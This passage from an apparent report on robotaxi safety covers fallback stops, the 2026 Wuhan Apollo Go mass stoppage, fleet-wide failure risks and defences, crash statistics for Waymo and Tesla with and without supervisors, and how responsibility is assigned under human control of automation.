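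Where the car has stopped matters just as much. If it is in a motorway lane, the operator has a strong reason to move it to the shoulder quickly. But a damaged car could swerve into the next lane, the link to the operator could drop partway through the move, or approaching drivers who expected the car to stay still could be confused when it moves. If the car is already on the shoulder, it may be better to stay there even if the automation is ready to continue, because rejoining fast traffic is also risky. In town, traffic is slower and drivers are more used to stopped vehicles, so the operator usually has more time.

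Kröger and Brettin worked through five of the causes as trees of yes-or-no questions, in two sessions with up to eight knowledgeable participants. This method can show how many decisions an operator faces, but not how often each one arises. In some situations, the operator could only choose between staying in an unacceptable place and making an unacceptably risky move. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car perhaps shouldn't drive where it can't stop acceptably, even if it drives well there. Applied strictly, this would rule out many narrow bridges and motorways without a shoulder.

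There are few rules on when a stopped car may set off again. EU law lets a fully automated car move once its self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. An ISO standard that Kröger and Brettin cite always requires a person to be involved. The Cruise crash supports the stricter rule, at least after a collision, because a self-check can't confirm that a problem is gone if the software has misdiagnosed it. The EU text gives no procedure for a car whose fault remains.

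A stopped car can also endanger people who are nowhere near it. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In March 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance until a first responder moved the car. The robotaxi hadn't hit anyone, so a safety record that counted only collisions would not include the incident. In bad weather, also in Austin, several robotaxis pulled over as designed but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

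Tandon and colleagues argue that cars need to interpret signals from people with authority at the scene, such as a police officer who waves them on. They cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds. The tests were run under controlled conditions, without smoke or anyone blocking the view. If cars obeyed gestures, designers would also have to decide how the person gesturing ranks against the other authorities. If a firefighter waves the car forward and the on-board check blocks the move because a hose looks like an obstacle, the designers face the same choice among advice, permission, limits and override.

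Their small collection of failures can't show how often stopping does harm, because nobody reports the stops that went well. They also say a sudden stop made the Cruise crash worse, but in Koopman's timeline the car dragged the woman only after it had started moving again. A company that blamed the stop might make its cars even quicker to clear the lane.

Kröger and Brettin limit their analysis to privately owned cars and note that fleets raise further problems. A shoulder may have room for one stopped car but not for ten, so a fallback that is safe for one car can block a road when many cars use it at once, as happened in the Wuhan stoppage.

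## Failures and attacks that hit many cars at once

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of the road in Wuhan, China. It was the first reported mass shutdown of robotaxis in the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*.

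### Two hours on the Third Ring Road

Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that passenger Lu Guanggu's car stopped abruptly one evening on an elevated stretch of Wuhan's Third Ring Road. The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody at customer service answered. About half an hour later, a recorded message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue".

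According to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, Lu was stuck in the car for almost two hours while lorries sped past on both sides and his calls from the rear-seat screen kept cutting out. The car then drove itself to the shoulder at around 10 p.m. He stayed inside because he didn't know where he could walk to. He had called the police himself, and they and an Apollo Go driver reached him at about 11 p.m.

Another passenger, Ms Zhou, saw a fault warning with an instruction not to open the door. Her car drove on for more than ten minutes before it stopped on an elevated road. Passing traffic police helped her out, and the company still charged her for the trip.

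Some passengers did get through. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes one who pressed the emergency button, reached a person in under 20 seconds, heard that the network had failed, and got out. Another passenger called more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to iFeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). It is unclear whether Baidu's staff were overwhelmed, as Waymo's were during the San Francisco blackout, or the emergency line failed along with the cars.

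### What the police confirmed

Early the next morning, the police said in a short notice that they had received the first call at 8:57 p.m. and that several cars had stopped and couldn't move. Their preliminary finding was that a system failure had caused it. They said all the passengers had got out and nobody was hurt.

The notice did not give the number of cars (The Star, *Wuhan police*, 2026). A traffic officer in a video put it at at least 100, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, while Carscoops (2026) reports around 200. Estimates of Baidu's Wuhan fleet range from about 400 cars (Sing Tao Headline, *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照*, 2026) to over 1,000 (Caixin Global, *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). Between a tenth and half of the fleet may therefore have stopped, and many of the other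 cars may have been parked at the time.

The police did not mention collisions. Wang reports that online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis, and Carscoops reports several collisions. Some rear-end crashes very probably happened, but none of these reports gives an official count.

The cause is much less certain. Customer service told passengers that the network had failed. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many simultaneous stops pointed to a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's servers rather than a fault in the driving software. iFeng's July commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) presented the lost connection as fact, and the site's August article attributed the stops to a fault in the cloud system. Neither article cites an investigation that supports its claim.

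Carscoops reports a rival account from an unnamed source, who said that Baidu's engineers had instructed the cars to stop and collect data on the spot. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, which credits Nikkei Asia and Reuters, attributes this account to the preliminary investigation and adds that the engineers acted without authorisation.

In the first account, the cars lost contact with the central control layer. In the second, they obeyed an order from it to stop. Lu's car eventually drove to the shoulder by itself, so its sensors and driving software probably still worked, but that fits either account. If his times are right, his car stopped soon after 8 p.m., well before anyone called the police. Ms Zhou's car kept going for a while with a warning on the screen. A gradual failure of the service would explain this a little better than a single order to stop, though passengers' memories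 of a frightening evening are weak evidence.

Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish the findings, and NOWnews expected a final report by the end of May. In late July, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause. FintecDaily found in early September that Baidu still hadn't disclosed it. Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), published on 27 November, describes the stoppage only as abnormal and gives no cause.

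### The permit freeze

In April, officials from four national ministries and agencies responded to the stoppage by summoning eight of China's robotaxi companies and telling them to inspect their own systems. On 14 April the industry ministry also ordered local governments to tighten their oversight of road tests, according to Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026).

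By the end of the month, the authorities had stopped issuing new permits, according to unnamed sources who spoke to Bloomberg. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* notes that Reuters could not verify this at the time. Companies could keep running the cars they had, but could not add more, start pilot projects or enter new cities. Even so, Caixin Global's *China robotaxi firms expand fleets despite regulatory pause* (2026) reports that Pony.ai had added 250 cars by late May, for a total of 1,700. It may already have held permits for them, or some of the cars may have been abroad.

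The national review ended in late June, and permits resumed city by city in July. One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen.

Baidu's own service in Wuhan resumed only partially in August, a slower return than headlines suggested. Residents saw its cars on the road from early July, some with safety drivers. On 3 August iFeng reported that people could book rides in three districts, but in one of them, according to FintecDaily, customers waited a long time and no car accepted the booking. In November, eight months after the stoppage, city authorities said Baidu was testing on the roads of one development zone to prepare for a staged return of commercial service, Huxiu reported.

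### Why averages hide a mass failure

A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables many cars at the same time. It can add very little to a fleet's average failure rate and still be the fleet's worst failure. The table illustrates this with two assumed failure rates for a fleet of 1,000 cars that run day and night.

| | Faults in single cars | Failure of a service all cars share |
|---|---|---|
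| Assumed rate | Once in 10,000 hours for each car | Once in 100,000 hours |
| Cars stopped each time | 1 | 1,000 |
| Average time between failures | 10 hours | About 11 years |
| Average number of cars stopped per 1,000 hours | 100 | 10 |

The shared service adds only a tenth to the average number of stops. In most years it adds none, so the company's statistics would look excellent until the whole fleet stopped.

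A city can easily cope with one stopped car every ten hours. But if 1,000 cars stopped at once, 20 recovery crews that each cleared two cars an hour would need 25 hours to clear them, and longer if the resulting traffic jams delayed the crews.

Independent faults almost never stop this many cars at once. At the assumed rate, three or more cars would stop within the same hour about once every nine months, and ten or more practically never would. When 100 cars stop in one evening, investigators can be confident that the stops have a common cause even before they identify it.

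Driving more cars does not help a company measure the risk of a fault in a service that all the cars share. By the same arithmetic as for staged updates, engineers need about 300,000 hours without a fault to show that it is rarer than once in 100,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars collects those hours in less than two weeks if the fault is in individual cars. For a shared service, it takes 34 years, because each hour counts only once, however many cars are connected. The company has to look for such faults in other ways, for example by disconnecting test cars from its servers to see what they do.

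### Failing together without a central order

Cars that run identical software have identical faults, so disconnecting them from every central system would not remove the risk of many failing at once. In November 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,500 cars after its robotaxis drove into closed freeway lanes in 11 cases, according to ITHome's *Waymo 召回近 4500 辆 Robotaxi 自动驾驶车辆，高速运营遭加州官方叫停*. The cases began on 1 October, and none caused a crash or an injury. The article does not suggest that a central order sent the cars there.

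These failures were spread over several weeks because each car had to come across a closed lane before it failed. Cars running identical software fail together if they all meet the trigger at the same time. The trigger can be a citywide power cut, a date that the programmers handled wrongly, or a security certificate that expires.

The case also shows that a central order can fail to fix a problem. On 6 November Waymo changed the area where its cars could drive, to keep them away from closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes coned off for construction. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company suspended its freeway trips across the country.

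### Attacks on connected vehicles

Past failure rates are a poor guide to the risk of an attack, because an attacker can choose when a fleet fails. A service that breaks down at random once in 11 years will probably do so on an ordinary day, but someone who has broken into it can wait for rush hour or an evacuation.

In the best-known demonstration, in July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used the mobile network to disable a Jeep Cherokee's accelerator from miles away. A journalist who had agreed to the test was driving the car on a motorway. Within days, the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles.

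Owners had to install the software update themselves or go to a dealer. But the manufacturer also had the attack blocked on the shared mobile network through which all these cars could be reached. This protected them all in one step, even if their owners did nothing.

In later cases the weakness was in the manufacturer's online services. In 2024 researchers found they could unlock, start and locate many Kia cars if they knew the number plate. In January 2025 researchers described a similar flaw in a Subaru staff website, which also exposed a year of location history for each car. Both companies fixed the flaws before the researchers published them. Neither flaw gave access to steering or brakes, but the same kind of weakness would be more serious at a robotaxi company, whose staff can order cars to stop or go somewhere else. Better protection inside the car would not help much, because the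 car would receive what looked like a valid order from the company.

In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo region, tested two electric buses inside a mine, where no outside signals could reach them. It found that Yutong, the Chinese manufacturer of the newer bus, had remote access for software updates and fault diagnosis, and could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter reported no case in which Yutong had done either. The other bus, an older model from the Dutch company VDL, had no remote updates.

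In the Norwegian scenario, the manufacturer already has access to the buses, so no intruder is needed. An operator can disconnect its buses from the manufacturer, but it then has to install safety updates by hand. A robotaxi operator is less free to disconnect its cars, because a driverless car needs some link to the people who assist it.

All these cases come from researchers or from an operator's own tests. They show that one weakness can expose many vehicles, but not how likely a real attack on a robotaxi fleet is.

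### Which defences would help

The five main defences protect against different causes, so the choice between them depends partly on what went wrong in Wuhan.

| Defence | If cars lose their link | If someone sends a bad order | If all cars have the same software fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local fallback | Helps if cars can leave the traffic lane | Helps only if cars may delay or refuse the order | May have the same fault |
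| Regional separation | Fewer cars stop at once | The order reaches one group | No help |
| Limit on cars per order | No help | Fewer cars obey it | No help |
| Two-person approval | No help | Helps if the second person really checks | No help |
| Diverse software | Helps only if the servers differ too | No help | Helps in part |

#### Local fallback

A car with a good onboard fallback can find a safe place to stop without outside help when it loses its connection. Zhu said the cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over. An industry insider quoted by HK01 defended the stops, saying they were probably a safety self-check that had worked as intended. Stopping in the lane may be reasonable for one car that can no longer rely on its sensors, but not for 100 working cars that have only lost a connection.

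According to iFeng's July commentary, a draft mandatory national standard in China, completed on 16 June, would require the on-board system to choose a reasonable response by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. That would directly address the Wuhan failure if a lost link caused it. A reasonable response might be to leave the fast road and let the passenger out at an ordinary stop. Driving for those few minutes without remote assistance would be a risk, but a smaller one than standing in the middle lane of an elevated road.

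The fallback should also include the passengers' emergency line. If that line runs through the same servers as the cars, a server failure will cut it off when many passengers need it. A separate connection costs little compared with a robotaxi, though the company would still need enough people to answer the calls.

#### Regional separation

A company can split its fleet into groups that use separate servers. Splitting the 1,000 cars in the earlier example into ten groups of 100 would not change the average number of stops. One of the groups would fail about every 14 months, but each failure would strand 100 cars instead of 1,000.

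This works only if the groups are truly separate. If they share a login system or cloud provider, a failure there still stops all of them. If each group covers one city, the company protects its other cities, but a failure can still stop every car in Wuhan. Mixing two or more groups on the same streets would be safer, because some cars could keep running when the others stop. But separation slows down repairs, since engineers have to make each change several times.

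#### Limits on a single order

If the engineers' order caused the Wuhan stoppage, the most direct protection would have been a limit on how many cars one order could stop. Collecting data from stopped cars hardly requires stopping 100 at once. The system could have accepted the order for five cars and refused to extend it to more until someone had seen where those five had stopped.

Other orders, such as one to stay out of a burning district, are useful only if they reach every car at once. The limit on how many cars an order can reach at a time should therefore depend on what the order does. An order to avoid an area is usually easy to reverse, so it can go to the whole fleet, but an order to stop immediately should reach only a few cars at a time.

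A strict limit slows the response to a real danger. If a new software version makes cars run red lights, and the system can stop only 20 cars a minute, stopping 1,000 cars will take 50 minutes. The company could allow a faster stop in such an emergency, but an intruder would look for that exception first. The part of the system that enforces the limit should therefore be separate from the part that sends orders.

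#### Two-person approval

Two-person approval requires one employee to prepare an order and another to confirm it. This works well against an engineer who acts alone, as in the rival account of Wuhan, and against a stolen password. It doesn't protect against a server that fails or sends orders automatically.

A second approver catches more honest mistakes when they judge the order independently. Suppose each person alone would overlook 10% of dangerous orders. If they judge separately, only 1% get past both. If the second person usually trusts the first and misses half of what the first missed, 5% get through. Showing the approver how many cars will stop, and on which roads, would probably help more than a box to tick. The second person also has to be available at once, because in California the company has only two minutes to pass on an emergency zone order.

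#### Diverse software

The last defence is to run different software in different cars, so that one fault can't affect them all. This is expensive, and the versions tend to be less different than their developers hope. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers or teams independently write the same program, and tested each version a million times. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. People find the same parts of a problem difficult and make similar mistakes in them.

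Waymo's November recall covered both its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, so the fault affected both despite their different hardware. A second version also wouldn't help if the danger lay in the task itself, such as getting past a closed lane with confusing cones.

A city can get some diversity more cheaply by licensing several companies. When Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan, Pony.ai and WeRide kept running their services elsewhere in China. If one company's fleet failed in a city with several, passengers could use another, though the stopped cars can still block the road for the other fleets, and all of them may depend on the same mobile network.

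## Crash records with and without a supervising human

Stoppages like the one in Wuhan are too rare to affect a fleet's crash rate, but the crash rate might show what happens when a company removes the human supervisor from the car. Waymo publishes enough data to calculate this rate for cars with nobody at the wheel, and Tesla has run robotaxis both with and without safety monitors.

### Waymo's own count

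By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes on city streets, leaving out motorways, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
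| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. With so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from about 85% to 99%. Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes with any injury, so the interval for those is narrower, roughly 79% to 85%. Both intervals account for random variation in Waymo's count but not for errors in the human benchmark.

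The reductions differ by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and hit and injured 7 pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169, probably because a robotaxi can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

Waymo's researchers published the method in two peer-reviewed papers, both with Kusano as lead author. The first covers 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes. The second covers 56.7 million miles and, according to Waymo's summary, found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The estimates have changed little while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

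Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, which people can make without a police report. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of newer cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference.

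Three of the six people who wrote Swiss Re's earlier study, which covered 3.8 million miles, also co-wrote Waymo's crash papers. Chen and Shladover (2024) also object, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, that Swiss Re had to estimate how far its insured drivers travelled each year, and an error in that estimate would distort the claim rate for human drivers.

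### A count by insurance researchers

The best outside check so far is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from IIHS, the insurers' research institute. The researchers read the written accounts of 736 crashes that companies reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would definitely or possibly have reported 22% of the crashes to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name.

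Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, with an interval from 60% to 75%. For crashes with injuries, the rate was 81% lower.

Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists, while Teoh and colleagues found a rate 19% higher than that of human drivers. But they had only three such crashes, and the uncertainty interval runs from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high.

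Companies write the crash accounts and may describe their own cars favourably. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read similar accounts and checked its answers against the coded fields in the same reports. The fields showed 26 crashes in which the automated car had struck the other party, but the model identified only 7 of them from the text. Using the coded fields, Jang still found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times one struck them. Human drivers strike and are struck equally often, so the cars' good record in rear-end crashes doesn't depend on flattering descriptions.

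### How much the human benchmark matters

Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS estimates 1.27. Part of the gap arises because Waymo adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police, which raises its rate by almost half. This adjustment explains nearly all of the difference between the two benchmarks in Phoenix and Los Angeles. The rest of the San Francisco gap probably comes mostly from location, because IIHS averages across the whole urban area while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most.

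Waymo's weighting is sensible, because dense districts have more crashes. But even against IIHS's lower figure, Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be 47% lower. That comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because its count includes injuries that nobody reported to the police. The choice of benchmark greatly changes the size of the reduction, but Waymo's rate is lower under both.

Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures. In 31 of the 64 crashes that IIHS counted, nobody was in the Waymo car, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo can reply that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployments are down as much as crashes with injuries.

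The average human driver is a fairly easy benchmark to beat, since the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend it as a measure of how people actually drive, though not of how well they could drive. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with sober drivers or taxi drivers, but says it lacks public data on how far those groups drive. David Zipper of MIT, quoted in Fortune (2026), objects that we don't yet know whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver.

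### Tesla's robotaxis, before and after the monitors left

Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. By February 2026, the company had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA (CBS News, *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*). Electrek estimated that the fleet had driven about 800,000 miles by mid-January, which works out to about one crash every 57,000 miles.

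EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) compares this with Tesla's claim that an average American has a minor crash every 229,000 miles. If the benchmark is instead one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, the robotaxis appear to crash almost nine times as often. As EVXL acknowledges, neither benchmark counts crashes the way the robotaxi reports do. Those reports include bumps that a human driver might never mention. According to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months*, the median speed before the crash in Tesla's 43 robotaxi reports was 1 mph, and the highest was 29 mph.

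Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company, counts 24 crashes without a monitor in nearly 2 million miles up to September. That is about one every 80,000 miles, so the cars seem to have crashed less often without monitors than with them.

Chance could easily produce a difference of this size with so few crashes, and Tesla had months to improve its software in between. Tesla also chose where to start without monitors. Electrek reported in March that only one unsupervised car operated at a time, in a small part of the Austin service area. The difference therefore does not show that monitors cause crashes. Electrek argued that monitors presumably prevented crashes, so the automation alone must be worse than the monitored record suggests. That is plausible, but the later figures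 can neither confirm nor refute it.

Tesla's own report is much more favourable. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* describes 3.1 million miles driven without a monitor up to 18 October, with no injuries. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance. But Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. It left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and someone went to hospital. Tesla also reports that its cars hit no pedestrians or cyclists. It estimates that human drivers would have hit 0.52 over the same distance, so they too would probably have hit none.

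Tesla's total for driverless miles excludes those driven with human monitors, as AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* points out. In December the company claimed more than 10 million autonomous miles without saying how many were supervised, according to UA.News' *Tesla robotaxis surpass 10 million autonomous miles*.

### Drivers who supervise their own Teslas

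Far more data exist for privately owned Teslas. According to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, North American drivers drove 9.48 billion miles in twelve months with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on. They had 1,579 crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, or one every 6 million miles. Teslas driven manually with active safety features had one every 2 million miles, and Tesla estimates the American average at one every 660,000.

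The ninefold advantage over the average driver comes from comparing fairly new cars with all vehicles on the road. The threefold advantage over other Teslas is more informative, but drivers choose when to switch the system on and may do so on easier roads. Tesla attributes a crash to the system if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it, so a crash still counts against the system when the driver takes over just beforehand.

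Crash rates for supervised cars measure the driver and the automation together. If the automation made one dangerous error every 100,000 miles and drivers corrected 59 out of 60, the car would have one serious crash every 6 million miles. The same automation without a driver would crash 60 times as often. A good supervised record therefore can't show that a car is ready to drive without supervision.

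Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report further deaths recorded in federal filings, but redactions make it hard to learn what the driver or the software did.

### Why the supervisor's effect stays hidden

| Record | Who could take over | Miles | What the crash count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless | Nobody in the car | 271.3 million | About 180 crashes with a reported injury |
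| Tesla robotaxis, monitored | A safety monitor | About 0.8 million | 14 reports, mostly minor |
| Tesla robotaxis, unmonitored | Sometimes a remote driver | Nearly 2 million | 24 reports, mostly minor |
| Private Teslas, supervised | The owner | 9.48 billion | 1,579 crashes with a restraint deployed |

No two rows differ only in whether a human supervised the car. Waymo's cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla's rely on cameras. The two companies' cars also run different software and drive on different streets. Even the two rows for Tesla's robotaxis cover different months and probably different software.

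Driverless cars can still get help from people. Waymo's cars can send questions to remote assistants, though the company won't disclose how often they do. Motorhead found that Tesla reported its automation as engaged in all five crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving, and that in two of those reports Tesla didn't mark the operator in the field meant for that purpose.

Waymo could provide a much closer comparison, because it has also run its cars with supervisors. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS considered possibly reportable to the police, 25 happened outside driverless operation. But Waymo publishes mileage only for its driverless cars, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for the supervised ones.

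### A fair test of the supervisor

To isolate the effect of a supervisor in the car, a company could randomly choose which cars carry one on each shift. All the cars would run the same software on the same streets and have the same remote help. People who didn't know which cars had supervisors would classify the crashes. They would count airbag deployments and injuries to people outside the car, but not injuries inside it, because a supervisor is one more person who can be hurt.

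Such a trial would be large. Suppose monitors halve the number of crashes and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* puts Waymo's rate at one reported crash every 98,000 miles, with most of these crashes minor. At that rate, each half of the trial would need about 5 million miles. At an average of 15 mph, the trial would need about 160 full-time monitors for a year. For crashes with airbag deployments, each half would need about 170 million miles, and the trial would need more than 5,000 monitors. The trial would also be acceptable only where the cars could already operate safely without a monitor.

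Without running a trial, Chen and Shladover compared the crash records of supervised automated cars, driverless Waymo and Cruise cars, and Uber drivers, all in San Francisco. Using one city removes the differences between cities, but supervised cars may be testing newer software or learning unfamiliar streets.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators and counts both real and simulated collisions. When an operator took over, engineers simulated what would have happened if the car had kept driving itself. The simulations reveal crashes that operators prevented, which crash reports can't, but the engineers have to assume how everyone else on the road would have reacted. A full account would also subtract any crashes that operators caused by taking over.

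Better reporting would be cheaper than either. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and place, and to separate driverless from supervised operation. If Tesla had done this, researchers could have compared each city's crash rate just before and after the monitors left.

### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet takes years to produce a useful number of them. The formula for rare faults in a staged software update applies here too, with r as the human death rate per mile and m as the miles a fleet drives without a death. At a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance needed to claim a lower rate with 95% confidence is

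$$m = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} = \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Any death raises the requirement.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the figure in the first row, but that figure applies only if nobody has died. Waymo includes deaths in its count of serious crashes and doesn't list them separately. It says it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. Tesla's robotaxis have driven about 1% of the distance needed.

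The threshold also depends on the benchmark. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the American rate for 2022 as 1.34, which would lower the threshold to about 224 million miles. Counting vehicles involved in fatal crashes, as IIHS does, lowers it further because a crash between two cars counts twice. On the streets IIHS studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The driverless Waymo cars in the study had none in 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none over the same distance.

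Small improvements take far longer to prove. If a fleet's death rate is 20% below the human rate, about 5 billion miles would produce 44 deaths instead of 54. Random variation often moves such a count by 6 or 7, so even after that many miles the company would have only about a 50% chance of showing the difference. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would need 24 years to drive that far.

### What waiting costs, and who bears the risk

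Waymo uses its record to argue against delay. It estimates that, driving just over 4 million miles a week, it prevents one serious-injury crash every eight days. It also cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying slightly safer cars now prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) similarly complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' record.

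If automated cars took over 10 billion miles of driving a year, with a death rate 10% below that of human drivers, they would cause 98 deaths a year instead of 109. Each year of waiting to deploy them would therefore mean 11 more deaths. Waiting would have no benefit if engineers could improve the cars just as quickly after deployment as before it.

But by the calculation used above, the fleet would need to drive more than 20 billion miles to have an even chance of proving that 10% advantage. A company deciding whether to deploy can only infer the effect on deaths from injuries and simulations. If the inference is wrong, early deployment leads to more deaths. Teoh and colleagues note that a bad crash can also delay better cars, since one crash at Uber and one at Cruise were enough to damage public confidence and shut down driverless programmes.

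Robotaxis might also add traffic instead of replacing human driving, which would reduce the benefit. But by Waymo's figures, injury crashes would increase only if its cars drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

The moral objection to early deployment is that it shifts risk onto people who didn't choose it, such as pedestrians, whereas passengers accept the risk by booking a robotaxi. Total deaths could fall while some people became less safe. Supporters can answer that pedestrians don't consent to drunk drivers either, but that answer works only if the risk to people outside the car falls too. Results for pedestrians and cyclists therefore matter more to this objection than the overall crash rate.

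Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, which is strong evidence against the objection in the cities where it operates. For cyclists, IIHS had too few crashes to confirm the improvement. Tesla doesn't have comparable evidence yet, because human drivers probably wouldn't have hit a pedestrian or cyclist either in the distance its unmonitored cars have driven. Tesla could keep monitors in its cars while it collects more evidence. It would grow more slowly, but people outside the cars would gain some protection if the monitors stayed alert.

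## Who is responsible under each arrangement

If a company keeps a monitor in the car, others can blame that person after a crash. That is fair if the monitor could have prevented the crash and neglected to. But the monitor may also get the blame when the automation failed too fast for anyone to react, or when the company designed the job so badly that attention was bound to lapse. The same can happen to remote assistants and fleet staff.

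### Blame without control

This problem is usually called a "moral crumple zone". A human operator takes the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, gave the problem this name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

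One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but an indicator in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it was shut and cut back the emergency cooling. Many accounts blamed the operators, though the designers had given them a misleading indicator.

Elish argues that the person nearest to the accident gets more of the blame than their share of the control justifies, though she doesn't claim that such operators did nothing wrong. To apply her argument to a self-driving car, we need a way to judge how much control each person had.

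### Two conditions for meaningful control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed an account of human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which focuses mainly on autonomous weapons. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in every shot but controls very little.

Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A car meets this condition if, for example, it slows down near a school bus because children might run out, and would behave differently if the bus were empty and parked.

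The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects. This person does not have to be at the controls when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of a crash, but we trace the crash back to the decision to drink before driving.

A car can therefore be under meaningful human control with nobody at the wheel, and can lack it even with an attentive driver. This makes the theory useful for comparing supervision with central control. However, it does not settle whose reasons count when a passenger's hurry conflicts with a pedestrian's safety, or how to divide the blame when tracing leads to several people.

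### The operator in Tempe

Uber's test car failed the tracking condition, because its software couldn't respond properly to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk.

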